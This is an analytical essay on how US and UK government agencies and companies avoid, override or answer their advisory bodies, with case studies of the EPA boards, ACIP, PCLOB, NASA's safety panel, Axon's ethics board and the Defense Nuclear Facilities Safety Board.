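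GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) reports that academics fell from 36 of the 47 members of the Science Advisory Board (77%) in January 2017 to 22 of 44 (50%) in March 2018. On the board that advises the EPA on its research, they fell from 11 of 17 to 3 of 15. The EPA replied that it had deliberately cut the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because a board with 77% of its members from one group was unbalanced. That is a reasonable reading of the Act's balance requirement, although a board that reviews science will naturally include many university scientists.

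GAO also found that the EPA had appointed 20 members to the Science Advisory Board and CASAC in fiscal year 2018 without the usual document in which career staff explain whom they recommend. Political managers instead chose from the full list of nominees after a series of briefings. The EPA said these briefings were more thorough than the paperwork. They may have been, but without the document, nobody can tell from the appointment files whether managers passed over the people their staff thought best qualified.

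Trial courts at first dismissed challenges to the grant rule, but in 2020 a federal judge in New York struck it down, and the D.C. Circuit also ruled against it. The courts objected that the EPA had not adequately explained why it abandoned its earlier practice, so another administration could presumably try again with better reasons. By then the rule had shaped appointments for more than two years, and CASAC had given its divided advice on fine particles.

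In October 2018, the EPA had also disbanded the panel of specialists helping CASAC with that review. Most of the dismissed specialists met on their own a year later and recommended an annual limit between 8 and 10 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA could ignore them, because its duty to explain applied only to CASAC's official advice. Most members of a later CASAC recommended the same range.

In March 2021 Michael Regan, the EPA Administrator under President Biden, dismissed every member of CASAC and the Science Advisory Board, saying he wanted to restore their integrity. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all their successors. The 2021 dismissals probably help explain why CASAC, previously divided over the fine-particle limit, became unanimous that it was too high, though new studies and one returning member's change of mind also contributed.

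### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can reject its advice, but the recommendations the CDC adopts determine which vaccines most private insurers must cover. Controlling the committee therefore matters more than controlling most advisory bodies.

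On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in the committee. Within days he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or the government's COVID-19 policies. This was the most prominent of many changes to the health department's advisory committees. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) counted 268 such committees and reported that by July 2025 the government had terminated 79 and left another 23 inactive.

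The new members soon departed from the committee's earlier advice. In June they voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In December they voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative. The CDC adopted both changes. Susan Monarez, whom the administration had fired as CDC director in August, told senators that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve the committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied it. If she is right, the CDC's agreement was certain before the committee voted, so it is not evidence of whether the advice persuaded anyone.

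In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. It did not first put the change to a vote of its advisory committee, even though officials had chosen the committee's members themselves.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Courts had seldom helped much in such cases. GAO noted that judges either refused to enforce the requirement of balance or deferred heavily to the agency's choices. But in March 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of most of the new members, along with the committee's votes and the January changes. The ruling was preliminary, based on who seemed likely to win, but it suggests that a court may intervene when an agency replaces a whole committee at once. Replacing members gradually, as their terms expire, would be much harder to challenge.

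### Narrowing the remit

An agency can also keep the members and give them less to do. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of nuclear reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

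The order could not go further because Congress requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a nuclear power plant and to report publicly on each. The committee can no longer count on work that the commission gave it by choice, but it still advises on the most important decisions. The FDA's drug committees had no comparable guarantee, and they went nine months without reviewing an application.

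The case for the order resembles Tidmarsh's. A committee that spends months on a design much like one it has already approved adds delay and may find nothing new. But somebody has to decide which issues are novel, and the agency has an interest in the answer.

### Is avoidance evidence that advice has force?

An agency would have little reason to make an effort to avoid advice that had no effect, so avoidance might be the best evidence that advisory bodies influence decisions.

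Replacing a committee's members is better evidence that its advice matters than holding fewer meetings is. Holding fewer meetings saves money, so an agency might do it because the advice is useless. Replacing the members saves nothing and brings bad publicity and lawsuits, so officials who do it must think the committee's advice matters to somebody. They need not think it would persuade them. They may fear its effect on judges, insurers or voters, or want a committee whose approval they can quote. Some may believe that the old members were biased.

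Avoidance also changes the rule for when an agency gains by going against its advisers. Suppose an agency would gain 10 by acting against their wishes and faces an expected penalty of 24 if it overrides them openly. Under the simple rule, it complies. But if it can avoid the advice at a loss of 4, by cancelling a meeting or appointing friendlier members, it gains 10 − 4 = 6, which is better than complying. Raising the expected penalty to 60 makes no difference, because the agency never overrides its advisers openly. It would comply only if the loss from avoidance rose above 10.

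Giving a committee stronger powers can therefore make an agency more tempted to avoid its advice. The agency has little reason to choose sympathetic members if it can ignore the committee without consequence, but much more reason if it must answer the committee's advice in court.

### What would protect an advisory body?

Compulsory referral is the most direct protection against an agency that prefers not to ask. It works best when a statute names the decisions that must go to the committee, as the law on reactors does, and doesn't let the agency explain itself instead. Its drawback, as Tidmarsh complained, is that the committee must review routine cases along with hard ones. A legislature could reduce the burden by letting the committee decide which cases to skip.

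Referring a question to a committee doesn't help if the agency can choose the committee's members. Members of most federal committees can be dismissed at any time. Fixed terms would help only if the law also prevented dismissal without good cause. The board that oversees government surveillance lost most of its members in 2025 even though they had fixed terms. Vacancies can also stop a body from working even if no one is dismissed, as when the nuclear weapons safety board lost its quorum. Members should therefore probably stay until their successors arrive.

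An agency would find it harder to pack a committee if outsiders appointed the members. The Clean Air Act reserves at least one of CASAC's seven seats for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, but the Administrator still chooses which member. Congress could let the academy fill several seats itself. An agency might trust such advisers less and tell them less, and the academy has interests of its own, since many of its members depend on federal research grants. If the agency and one or more outside bodies split the appointments, no single official could replace the whole committee in a day.

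## Does publishing the advice make it harder to ignore?

Publishing advice makes it harder for an agency to ignore, but only if somebody outside the agency can and will act on it. In 2014 a privacy board published a report against the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, and Congress ended the programme the next year, shortly after the law behind it expired. NASA's safety panel published its concerns about the space shuttle before the Columbia accident, with little effect.

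Outsiders also need to know what the agency did about the advice. Most of the committees in GAO's 2020 audit tried to track this, but they did not always publish the results. When GAO widened its sample to 20 committees, it found that the agency's responses were fully public for two and partly public for ten. The counts were the same for information on whether the agency had carried out the recommendations.

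The agencies told GAO that they took hundreds of actions a year in response to these committees. That may well be true, but a journalist or congressional aide would have trouble checking it. Whether an agency gains by overriding advice depends partly on the chance of being noticed, and publishing the advice does little to raise that chance if nobody can see the override.

GAO recommended that the General Services Administration encourage committees to post agencies' responses online. The administration has encouraged this since December 2020 but does not require it. GAO also suggested that Congress require committees to post online the papers that the Federal Advisory Committee Act already opens to inspection. Congress had not done so by February 2026, according to GAO.

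### The privacy board and the telephone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews the US government's counterterrorism programmes and recommends changes, which the intelligence agencies may reject. Its five members can read classified material, and the law requires the board to publish its reports as far as secrecy rules allow.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The NSA justified the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

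The board published its report on the programme in January 2014. By three votes to two, it concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The board had looked for cases, including classified ones, in which the records helped, but could not find "a single instance" in which they had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The two dissenting members thought the programme was lawful and wanted to keep it with more safeguards.

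In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. The telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain specific ones. The NSA gave up this narrower programme in early 2019.

The board was not solely responsible for this change. A review group appointed by President Obama had recommended a similar one in December 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Six days before the board published its report, Obama announced that he would end the programme in its existing form. The board had already briefed him on its conclusions, so its advice may have influenced his decision, but publication did not.

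Publication probably mattered more in Congress and the courts. Officials had credited NSA surveillance with helping to stop dozens of terrorist plots, and few of their critics could check this. After January 2014, the critics could quote a board that had seen the classified evidence. The appeals court also recounted the board's conclusions in its opinion. But all of this depended on Snowden's disclosures, because if the programme had still been secret, the board could have described it only to officials and to members of Congress with access to classified material.

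### The board's own count

In PCLOB's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022), the board's staff assessed what had happened to the recommendations in three of its reports. These covered the telephone records, a presidential directive about electronic surveillance, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant.

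| Report | Recommendations | Implemented | Implemented in part | Under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Section 702 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Presidential directive | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 18 | 5 | 3 |

By this count, the government had fully implemented 69% of the recommendations and had not flatly rejected any. But the board's staff did the grading, and they credited changes made by Congress as well as by the agencies. They also stopped assessing a recommendation once a change in law or policy overtook it. The public count leaves out two activities where outsiders could have applied the least pressure, the CIA's use of financial data and an NSA search tool called XKEYSCORE, because the staff's assessments of the reports on them were still classified.

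One of the partly implemented recommendations shows how other people can use published advice. The board had urged the government to release important past opinions of the secret court that supervises this surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested such opinions under the Freedom of Information Act. The government identified 79, released redacted versions of 73 and withheld six. The foundation sued for the six and lost. In August 2022 the government released redacted versions of them anyway, along with one it had overlooked.

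The government released the last six in August 2022, though no court had forced it to. The staff chose that same month as the cut-off for their assessment. Officials may have wanted a better grade, but the timing could be a coincidence. The government still had not reviewed the court's opinions from before July 2003.

### The same board, ten years later

The board had less success when it returned to Section 702. The programme targets foreigners but also collects messages between them and Americans, and the FBI can search this material for a particular American's name or email address. In September 2023 the board recommended, again by three votes to two, requiring court approval for such searches.

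Section 702 would expire in April 2024 unless Congress renewed it, so Congress was an obvious audience for the report. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed the law without that requirement.

The board's 2014 report gave opponents of the surveillance more leverage than its 2023 report did. In 2014 the board found the telephone programme close to useless, so members of Congress could credibly threaten to let Section 215 expire, and it did lapse briefly before they passed the new law. In 2023 the board called Section 702 valuable and recommended renewing it with changes. Few members of Congress were prepared to lose the programme to get the warrant requirement.

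Congress tightened the FBI's rules in 2024. The bureau's searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board had helped expose misuse of these searches, but so had the surveillance court, and the FBI had already begun to change its procedures.

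### Removing the people who publish

The right to publish advice does little without independent members to exercise it. On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their positions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and the administration dismissed them. The third Democrat also left, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of a board that needs three for a quorum.

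LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the "sole purpose" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and so keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treats privacy. In May 2025 a district judge ordered their reinstatement, but in July the appeals court suspended the order. The court thought the government would probably win because the statute did not clearly limit the President's power to remove members.

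The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot protect Federal Trade Commission commissioners from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling relied on the commission having executive power, because it issues binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The justices declined to say exactly where executive power ends.

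The privacy board does none of those things, so its members might still have a case for protection. Courts could conceivably give more protection to people who can only advise and publish than to people who can make binding decisions. But Congress would probably have to write the protection into the statute explicitly, given what the appeals court said in 2025. The case was apparently undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board.

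Reports continued to appear under the board's name. In April 2026, when Section 702 was again due to expire, the staff published a report that largely praised it and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Nextgov that this was "not a real PCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that in October 2024 the full board had adopted the rules for working without a quorum.

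The staff may be right about the searches, since an FBI agent afraid of breaking the rules could miss a real threat. But a favourable report is more useful to the government if readers think an independent board wrote it. An administration that gains control of such a body can therefore benefit from its right to publish, as well as silence its criticism.

### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the space shuttle's loss, describes the panel as a senior advisory committee meant to review NASA's safety studies and operations plans.

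The panel published a report every year. In the spring of 2002 it warned that tight budgets and short-term planning were delaying improvements to the shuttle. In April of that year Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts.

The panel had warned mostly about ageing equipment, lost staff and postponed upgrades, and had not predicted the accident. Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and NASA's managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

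Blomberg's warning would have been hard to act on anyway. He was worried about the years ahead rather than the next flight, so he was not asking anyone to stop a launch. A member of Congress who agreed with him could vote for a larger NASA budget and hope the agency spent it on safety.

NASA had also replaced five of the panel's nine members before the accident. It said it wanted people with newer skills, but some of the removed members thought NASA was punishing them for their criticism. After the accident, critics, including the investigators, complained that the panel had too little influence. All nine members resigned in September 2003, saying this would let NASA rebuild the panel.

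The resignations seem to have helped a little. Congress kept the panel, and in 2005 it required the members to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA. It also asked them to judge whether NASA was complying with the accident investigators' recommendations.

That same year, NASA launched the shuttle despite another advisory group's published findings. The investigators had set 15 conditions for flying the shuttle again, and NASA had appointed a task group to check whether it had met them. In June 2005 the task group announced that NASA had not fully met three, including one about preventing foam from coming off the tank. The group did not say that flying would be unsafe, and NASA decided to accept the remaining risk.

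The shuttle Discovery took off in July. A large piece of foam came off its tank but missed the orbiter, and NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year. Newspapers had reported the unmet conditions, so they were almost certain to be noticed, but nobody outside NASA who could have stopped the launch wanted to.

### A police force's ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area in England, employs its own data scientists to build predictive tools. Since 2019 an ethics committee has advised the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner on these projects. It can recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop, but the force decides. The committee's papers and minutes are public, which is unusual in policing.

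The best-known project was a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The force was leading its development with Home Office money, and other forces might have used it. In 2020 the developers told the committee that a coding error had made the tool look far more accurate than it was. The committee would not support the project in that form, and work stopped before police had used the tool in operations.

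This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the developers had found the error themselves and might have abandoned such an inaccurate tool without advice. But journalists learned of the failure from the committee's papers, so other forces considering similar tools could learn of it too.

Marion Oswald, the law professor who chaired the committee, and her colleagues wrote much of the research on it. They report that the committee's questions led the force's analysts to revise proposals, often by explaining more clearly what a tool was for or what data it used. They also say that follow-up was weak because members did not always find out what became of the tools they had reviewed. Because Oswald has an interest in the committee's reputation, her criticism of it is more persuasive than her praise.

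Advice that the force ignored is much harder to find. The committee publishes its recommendations, but there seems to be no public list of what the force did about each one. Outsiders can learn about projects that came back to the committee revised. If a project never came back, the force may have dropped it or gone ahead anyway.

### Resigning in public

Advisers can also attract attention by resigning. Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board published a report advising against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

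In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

This is fairly good evidence of influence. Axon had announced the plan despite the board's vote, and it changed course only when members were leaving and the press was paying attention. But the public had reacted badly to the idea of armed drones in schools, and Axon might have changed course anyway.

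The resignations also had a drawback. Members can use the threat of resigning only once, and those who carry it out have no say in later decisions. Axon replaced the board with a new group of advisers, and in December 2025 the company began testing body cameras with face recognition with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The old board had prevented this in 2019, though it might not have done so again.

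In Britain, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on how strictly to control each drug. The government moved cannabis into a stricter class in January 2009, against the council's advice. That October the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, for publicly criticising government policy. Nutt had argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Five other members had resigned in protest by mid-November.

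The protest did not change drug law, and cannabis remained in the stricter class, but it did change the rules for treating advisers. In March 2010 the government published principles in which it promised to respect advisers' academic freedom and to explain decisions that went against scientific advice. The principles carry no penalty, so a minister who breaks them risks little more than brief public embarrassment.

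The government also made future resignations less of a threat. The law had required the council to include people from particular professions, such as veterinary medicine, so when its veterinary member resigned in 2010, some people questioned whether the council could still lawfully give advice. Parliament removed the requirement in 2011.

### Does publicity make advisers less frank?

Publication could make the advice worse. Advisers who expect to see their words in a newspaper may avoid saying anything awkward, and officials may stop telling them about problems. Agency and committee officials told GAO that having to respond formally to every recommendation could make agencies less receptive to future ones. This concern is plausible, though we should discount it somewhat because these officials would have had to do the extra work.

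The best evidence about frankness comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 1993 its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared their discussions before and after this change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement.

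Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later studied the transcripts with software that identifies the topics people discuss. They found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly once they knew the public would read their words, but also conformed more. They judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

This committee makes decisions rather than recommendations, and its members, unlike part-time advisers, have careers at stake. The result still suggests that the objection is partly right. It applies more to publishing what each member said than to publishing what the group concluded. The privacy board publishes its conclusions and any dissents, but members can argue in private first. Committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act usually have to deliberate in public, so the objection may apply more strongly to them.

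There is less evidence on whether agencies become more secretive when advice is published, and it is mixed. The privacy board (PCLOB) publicly condemned the telephone programme in 2014, but this does not seem to have reduced its access to information. By 2022, according to the board, the intelligence agencies were routinely giving it copies of court decisions and of reports to Congress. But the board is legally entitled to the information it needs, so its experience may not apply to most advisory bodies, which have to rely on goodwill.

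Agencies can also delay publication if they control the timing. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government was 72 days late in releasing a court ruling on Section 702 while Congress was considering whether to renew the law. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. The ruling came from judges rather than advisers, but the government could delay an advisory report in the same way if it has to clear the text first. A report released after the vote is much less useful to the people who wanted to cite it.

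### Who has to read it?

The right to publish advice makes it easier to see when an agency overrides it, but someone else has to penalize the agency for doing so. An advisory body that wants its published advice to matter should therefore find out who can impose a penalty and what they will soon have to decide.

The privacy board could time its work to the expiry dates of surveillance laws, because a programme would end unless Congress voted to renew it. NASA's panel reported once a year, regardless of when decisions were due. It might have done better if, before each year's budget vote, it had published a short list of the repairs it wanted. This would not have helped with the foam, which the panel had not identified as the main danger.

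Readers also need to be able to tell whether the agency has complied. That is easy to check when the advice is "Do not put Tasers on drones" or a recommendation to release a particular set of court opinions. A warning that safety margins are shrinking gives them no clear way to check, because NASA could agree, spend a little more money and truthfully report that it had acted.

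## Does a duty to reply make agencies act?

A duty to reply usually gets an agency to accept advice on paper, but does much less to make the agency carry it out. The US Department of Energy seems to have accepted all but one of the about 60 formal recommendations its nuclear safety board has made since 1990. But it has taken years to carry out the recent ones, and in 2026 it stopped answering many of the board's requests.

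### An adviser for the nuclear weapons complex

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board) oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites where the Department of Energy builds and maintains nuclear weapons or handles the waste. Congress created it in 1988, after the Chernobyl accident and revelations about conditions at the department's ageing plants. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress wrote for the Board, explains why the Board is not a regulator. Many policymakers feared that full regulation would delay weapons production so badly that it would amount to "unilateral disarmament", but they also knew that the public no longer trusted the department to supervise itself.

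Congress compromised by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an adviser that is hard to ignore. The Board cannot write rules or fine anyone, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), but it must publish its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must answer them in writing. It can also issue subpoenas, hold hearings and require the Department of Energy to report to it. The department must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Board has about 110 staff, including resident inspectors at five sites, and publishes the inspectors' weekly reports.

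The Board is one of the best tests of oversight without regulatory power, because so much of the department's work is secret. But the Board has so many other powers that its record can't show what a duty to reply would achieve alone.

### From draft to completion

The Board first sends the Secretary a draft of each recommendation and considers the department's comments. After that the law sets out a timetable, which the Department of Energy (2026) describes in its annual report to Congress on the Board:

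1. The Board publishes the final recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. Within 45 days, the Secretary must accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part. The Board can allow more time.
3. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
4. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
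5. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce an implementation plan, or 135 if it notifies Congress and the Board that it needs longer.
6. The department must complete the plan within a year, or tell Congress why it is late and when it will finish.

This procedure makes rejecting a recommendation more troublesome than accepting it, at least at first. Suppose we measure the burden on a department in points. Rejecting a recommendation adds 10 points for paperwork and embarrassment. Accepting it adds 2, doing the work adds another 20, and each annual report explaining a delay adds 1. A department that does not want to do the work is better off accepting the recommendation and then reporting delays. Its burden would be 7 points after five years and would take eight years to equal the burden of rejection.

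These numbers are invented, but the department says most plans take more than a year. We should therefore expect a high acceptance rate under this law even if the department thinks poorly of the advice.

### Was the 2019 rejection the first?

In June 2019 the Board warned that an earthquake or large fire at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina could expose people to dangerous amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. In September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, rejected the recommendation because, it said, work already under way dealt with the Board's concerns and further action would duplicate that work.

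Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, announced in *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites* (2019) that it had confirmed this as the department's first rejection. The claim is probably right. Offenhauer found that the department had accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first two decades and written a plan for each. It seems to have written plans for all the recommendations made in the following decade too. Partial rejections are harder to count, because a Secretary can accept a recommendation in a covering letter and dispute much of it in the enclosure.

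The Board's numbering implies that it has made a little over 60 recommendations. One was rejected outright, which gives an acceptance rate of about 98%, higher than any of the agreement rates for the FDA. But the Board made about half of them in its first five years of work, none from 2016 to 2018, and only four since the start of 2019. According to GAO, outside reviewers in 2018 blamed the Board's troubles mainly on a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among its members.

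Older facilities may also have become safer, leaving the Board less to recommend. The Board relies heavily on letters, which the Secretary does not have to accept or reject. In fiscal year 2024 it sent 20 letters about safety problems, 10 of which required the department to report back. The acceptance rate therefore covers only a small part of the Board's advice, just as the FDA's agreement rate covers only the drugs that go to a committee.

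### Recommendation 2020-1

The Board's Recommendation 2020-1, on nuclear safety requirements, shows how much can happen between a reply and a result. In August 2018 the department had proposed changes to its main nuclear safety rule. Contractors who run its facilities must analyse possible accidents and the controls that would prevent them. The department wanted to stop approving the annual updates to these analyses, arguing that it already approved significant changes through another process. The Board thought the proposals would weaken the rule.

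The Board published its 11-part recommendation in March 2020. The Secretary, Dan Brouillette, replied 90 days later, twice the basic time limit. He partly accepted three parts and rejected the other eight, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020). He rejected five because the department was already considering those subjects as it revised the rule, and three because they were outside the scope of the revision. Either reason is defensible, but together they let him reject a proposal whether or not the revision covered its subject. He did promise to study whether the department should propose further changes on the three subjects outside the revision.

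The department issued its new rule in October 2020, without the annual approvals. In June 2021 the Board reaffirmed its recommendation in a revised version with 13 parts. That September a new Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, accepted all 13. The law allows 30 days for a final decision, but she took 99, perhaps because the department treated the revised version as a new recommendation.

Granholm conceded less than this suggests. In her letter, included in the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), she maintained that the existing rules already provided adequate protection. Three of the 13 parts involved further changes to the safety rule. She accepted these "with the understanding" that the department could not commit to any particular outcome, since that would conflict with the law on how agencies make rules.

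The Board had also changed its request. In 2020 it asked the department to keep the annual approvals, at least while it investigated why contractors struggled to submit their updates on time. By 2021 the approvals had ended, and the Board asked instead for periodic reviews and an independent study of what had gone wrong. The department went from accepting three of 11 parts in its first reply, none of them fully, to accepting all 13 in its second, but some of that improvement came from the change in what the Board asked for.

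The department was supposed to finish its implementation plan in one year. By the end of September 2024, it had completed 11 of the plan's 17 milestones, and it then told the Board that three others would be late. By May 2026 it had started work on those three, but had paused all revisions of its standards and directives to comply with executive orders. In July, nearly five years after Granholm accepted the recommendation, the Board told Congress that it was still waiting. The department had still confirmed only 11 milestones as complete.

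The pause ended for some directives in August 2026, when the department revised 46 of them and cancelled four, according to a letter from senators posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026). The senators fear that the changes weaken safety. It is unclear whether any of the revisions does what Recommendation 2020-1 asked for.

### Accepted, completed, safer

The department's replies to the Board's last four recommendations are a poor guide to what it did next:

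| Recommendation | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-1, accident hazards at the Pantex weapons plant | Accepted | Work finished by January 2024; Board closed the case in January 2025 |
| 2019-2, tritium at Savannah River | Rejected | New safety analysis and controls in October 2024 |
| 2020-1, nuclear safety requirements | Partly accepted, then accepted | 11 of 17 milestones completed by September 2024; others late |
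| 2023-1, moving radioactive material within sites | Accepted | Plan issued in October 2024; one of six deliverables reported by September 2025 |

The strongest case for the procedure is Pantex, a Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, although the changes there took almost five years instead of one. After NNSA reported that it had finished, the Board asked for a briefing on whether the changes had worked, and closed the recommendation only after hearing the results.

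At Savannah River, the department rejected the recommendation but later improved safety, which its reply alone would not show. Its new analysis of the tritium facilities added controls against fires, vehicle crashes and accidents while lifting heavy loads. NNSA had said in 2019 that this analysis was nearing completion, so it might have made the improvements without the Board. But the analysis took another five years, and the Board raised concerns about the facilities throughout.

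The Board made its recommendation on transport after finding that Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had not analysed certain accidents, such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a cliff. The department accepted the recommendation and produced a plan. Even if it finishes the plan, somebody still has to use the new analysis to choose safer routes or better containers.

Some of the clearest physical improvements followed letters from the Board. In July 2021 it wrote about uranium left in disused equipment at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which could start an accidental chain reaction if enough of it collected in one place. The plant permanently isolated five more pieces of this equipment in fiscal year 2025, and the department describes this as a response to the Board's concerns. The department was telling Congress how well it cooperates with the Board, so it had some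 reason to give the Board too much credit.

In September 2025 the department told the Board that the ageing hoists at its underground waste repository in New Mexico were a reliability problem but not a safety problem. The same month, a contractor finished repairing one of the shafts. The department was evidently willing to do at least some of the work while disputing the reason for it.

The Board has had less success at Los Alamos. In October 2025 it reported that the department was putting new production capacity at the plutonium facility ahead of safety projects, including better fire protection (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). In June 2026 a fire broke out there in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous materials. The test being run did not involve nuclear material, but the Board's inspectors pointed out that most of the facility's gloveboxes lack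 automatic fire suppression and that similar preventable incidents had happened in recent years (Nuclear News, *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion*, 2026).

We can't tell from any of this how much safer the Board has made the weapons complex. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that even a very useful adviser might not visibly reduce their number.

### What one member can do

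The Board should have five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and it needs three for a quorum. It has had fewer than three since January 2025. Most accounts date the loss of the quorum to that month, but a letter from the campaign group Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025) describes the two remaining members as having a quorum for one year. On either account, the Board lost its quorum by October 18, 2025, when Thomas Summers finished his term and left Patricia Lee as the only member.

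A law for fiscal year 2020 stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so the Board shrinks without any dismissals whenever the President does not nominate replacements. Before he left, Summers said he understood that the administration was vetting two people, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*. In August 2026 the Board still had one member. Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

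Summers had delegated some of the Board's powers to its staff, including the power to require reports from the department. Inspectors remain at their posts, and the staff can still investigate. During a lapse in government funding, the department sent most of NNSA's federal employees home, but contractors continued nuclear work and the Board kept monitoring them, according to an April 22 letter from DNFSB (2026). But the Board can no longer make formal recommendations, which are the only advice the Secretary must accept or reject within 45 days. A President can therefore suspend the strongest part of the duty to reply by leaving seats on the Board empty.

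The duties that remain have also weakened. DNFSB (2025) told Congress in July 2025 that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months. Over fiscal year 2025, the department answered 181 requests with more than 3,000 documents. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported late replies but still no formal denials. In July 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials in six months and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history". During those six months, the department answered three of the Board's reporting requirements but sent none of the overdue work on open recommendations.

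In an April 29 letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) complained that some career officials blamed the missing quorum for the lack of replies. The Board answered that the department must cooperate whether or not the Board has a quorum. The timing suggests that the missing quorum was not the only reason, because the department answered most requests during the first nine months of 2025, when the Board already had only two members. Access became much worse in early 2026, and in March two senior officials told staff that the department could refuse information it considered outside the Board's jurisdiction.

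The law gives the Board the right to decide what information it needs, though the department has an argument for closing meetings to it. Some of the closed meetings dealt largely with buildings that the Board does not oversee, and officials may discuss half-formed plans more freely without an outsider listening. But NNSA also stopped cooperating with a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, saying it had to consider whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. It seems to be, because a faulty tester could send electricity into a weapon.

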